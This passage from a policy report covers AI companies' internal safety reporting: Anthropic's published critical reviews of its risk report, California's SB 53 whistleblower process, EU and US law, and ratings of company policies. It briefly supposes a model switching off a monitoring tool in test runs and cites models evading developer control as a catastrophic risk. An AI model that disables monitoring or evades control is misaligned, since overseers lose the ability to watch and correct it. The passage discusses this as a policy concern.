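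Both sets of reviewers saw evidence that was not in the report. They agreed with its overall conclusion but questioned some of its evidence and arguments. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with the reviews but did "not endorse every concern" in them, and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements.

This is a good way to pass on criticism without endorsing it. Readers got the critics' names and own words, along with the report team's general position on the criticism. The report team also explained why it had not waited for full agreement.

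The test was favourable, though, because the report was a practice exercise, the reviewers accepted its main conclusion, and no product launch depended on the result. It would take more courage to publish a review in which an internal team called a planned release unsafe. The team continued its work after the pilot, and METR (2026) received a draft of the team's own review while reviewing a later report on Claude Opus 4.6.

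Anthropic had one of its AI models, Mythos 5, write a critical review of a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report, and published the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out, misrepresented or needlessly redacted anything Anthropic knew.

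The review took 24 minutes and was mostly favourable. But it described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and noted repeated failures in a system for keeping certain data out of training. It also criticised Anthropic for entirely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said the first two would have deserved more detail if there had been more time, but published the report anyway.

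The review also showed that senior people had argued both for and against Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but readers didn't learn who had disagreed or why. An AI model can search thousands of messages for things a report omits, and it doesn't risk a promotion by pointing them out. But Anthropic trained the model, chose what to show it and was using it to review an assessment of Anthropic's own models, so the model's review can't replace a signed one by the people who disagreed.

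### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

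The process works as follows:

1. An employee reports, in good faith, information suggesting either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.
2. Each month, the company updates the employee on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
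4. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person.

The quarterly rule is unusual because it requires concerns to reach directors whether or not any manager supports them. A manager who disagrees can explain why, but can't keep the report from the board. Directors don't have to act on it, and a report made just after one quarterly update may wait nearly three months for the next. The law doesn't require the company to delay a release in the meantime.

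The exception for accused leaders partly addresses the problem Sutskever faced in 2023, when he feared that Altman would learn of his complaint. If an employee accuses the chief executive, the other officers and the directors must still receive the report, but the exception doesn't stop any of them from telling the chief executive about it.

The act covers few people and few subjects. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have a right to use the anonymous process, so an engineer in another department who notices the same danger does not. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological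 weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

Transformer noted that SB 53 defines employees more narrowly and sets higher thresholds for what information it protects than SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed. The researcher's job would probably qualify her for protection, but her evidence might not meet the threshold. A model switching off a monitoring tool could be an early sign that it will evade control, but six test runs would rarely establish a substantial danger of mass casualties.

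She might have a stronger case if the company had ignored its own published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, so breaking it can also break the law. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. An employee could therefore find a breach of the scaling policy that Anthropic would investigate under its own rules but that didn't violate SB 53.

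SB 53 also forbids developers from retaliating against these employees for making protected disclosures to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An email to a manager can therefore count as a protected disclosure. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law does little to protect someone in Korbak's position unless another law applies.

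AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI met SB 53's core structural requirements, but that its policy left out the required monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and separate process for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI must follow the law either way and may already do all of this, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know to expect a monthly update. However, OpenAI does not limit its anonymous line to the employees SB 53 covers.

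### European and federal rules

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive protects far more people, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, shareholders and people who help someone make a report. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months and have an impartial person or team follow up reports. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance handles follow-up in the EU. The company also promises there not to reveal the identity of the person reporting to anyone except authorised staff without that person's consent, unless the law requires it.

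The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Under the EU's AI Act, this protection was due to extend explicitly to reports of breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, according to Transformer, the EU also launched a secure online tool for reporting concerns about AI companies.

A technical disagreement may be easier to report as a legal violation in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher who thinks her company's tests are badly inadequate could argue that it has failed in that duty. OpenAI's EU terms protect good-faith reports even when it is uncertain how a law applies. The researcher would still need to connect her objection to a legal obligation, and a reasonable difference of opinion over a two-week delay might not be enough.

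The directive also protects some people who go public. An employee may qualify if she has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Companies therefore have an incentive to answer reports made in the EU, because ignoring one may give the employee legal grounds to tell a newspaper.

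The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed it by January 2026, according to AIWI. Transformer wrote that new federal protections were unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration was more interested in preventing states from regulating AI. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that any federal law would need to define risk carefully. A law that protected reports of dangers to public health, for example, might not clearly cover reports about a model that was becoming dangerously persuasive.

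American employees who report a concern only inside their company can lose some legal protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AIWI advises AI staff to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

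AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. About three-quarters of the people the SEC rewarded had also reported internally first. If that proportion held for everyone who reported wrongdoing, people who started internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. This comparison is rough because people who win rewards are not typical. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

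In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) proposed standards that lawmakers could use to improve these rules. Their recommendations cover which disclosures, people and behaviour a law should protect, where people should be able to report, what remedies they should have, and what employers and government agencies must do.

### What outside ratings measure

Published ratings mostly measure whether companies disclose their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) measured whether outsiders could read a company's policy, while a separate indicator covered the policy's quality. In November 2025 it listed OpenAI as having a public policy and Anthropic as planning to share more soon. Anthropic published its partial policy the following month, so that part of the rating is out of date.

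AIWI's comparison uses three levels of disclosure. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. Level 1 requires it to disclose the policy itself, including who is protected, how investigations work, what the deadlines are and how to appeal. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were.

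| Company | Policy public, in AIWI's comparison | Outcomes public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No, though it has published a partial policy | No |
| Google DeepMind | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No |

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its reporting policy was public, but AIWI lists it as not public. The two probably disagree about whether a general code of conduct counts as a public policy. AIWI's standard is more useful to an employee deciding whether to report a dangerous model, because she needs to know who would investigate and how long it would take.

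AIWI has also assessed the content of OpenAI's policy. It compared the 2024 version with the EU directive and with best-practice principles from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, then sent OpenAI its findings. In a preliminary review of the 2026 version, AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so AIWI can't take credit for all the changes.

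AIWI found that OpenAI still gave employees who disagreed with an outcome no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. This is a serious gap for disputed judgements, because Compliance can decide that the right people are handling a concern and leave the employee with no defined next step. An NRC employee, by contrast, can appeal to the agency's top career manager. AIWI's separate review of seven developers, *AI labs' internal channels*, found wide differences in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviewers.

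In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks on risk management in general, not on how well hotlines work. They found unclear decision rights, which also matter for reporting. If a framework doesn't name who must approve a release, an employee can't easily show that the wrong person approved it.

These ratings can't show whether a channel works, because no major AI company publishes regular figures on its use. Outsiders don't know how many safety concerns staff have reported, how many reached a board committee, how long replies took, how many reporters later left or whether any report delayed a release. AIWI reports that Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its system in a review with METR. Anthropic has also committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy, but not to publishing the results.

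Companies in other industries publish more about whistleblowing. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also notes that Google ranked in the bottom three in an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies there.

A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies found that those with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study can't show that reporting prevented the fines, because firms with more reports may be better run in other ways. It does suggest that a large number of reports is not in itself a bad sign, though companies may worry that it looks like one.

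An AI company could publish yearly totals of reported concerns without exposing anyone, grouping small numbers together if necessary. For disputed judgements, the most useful figures would be how many concerns reached the decision-maker before the decision took effect, and how many of those received a reply with reasons.
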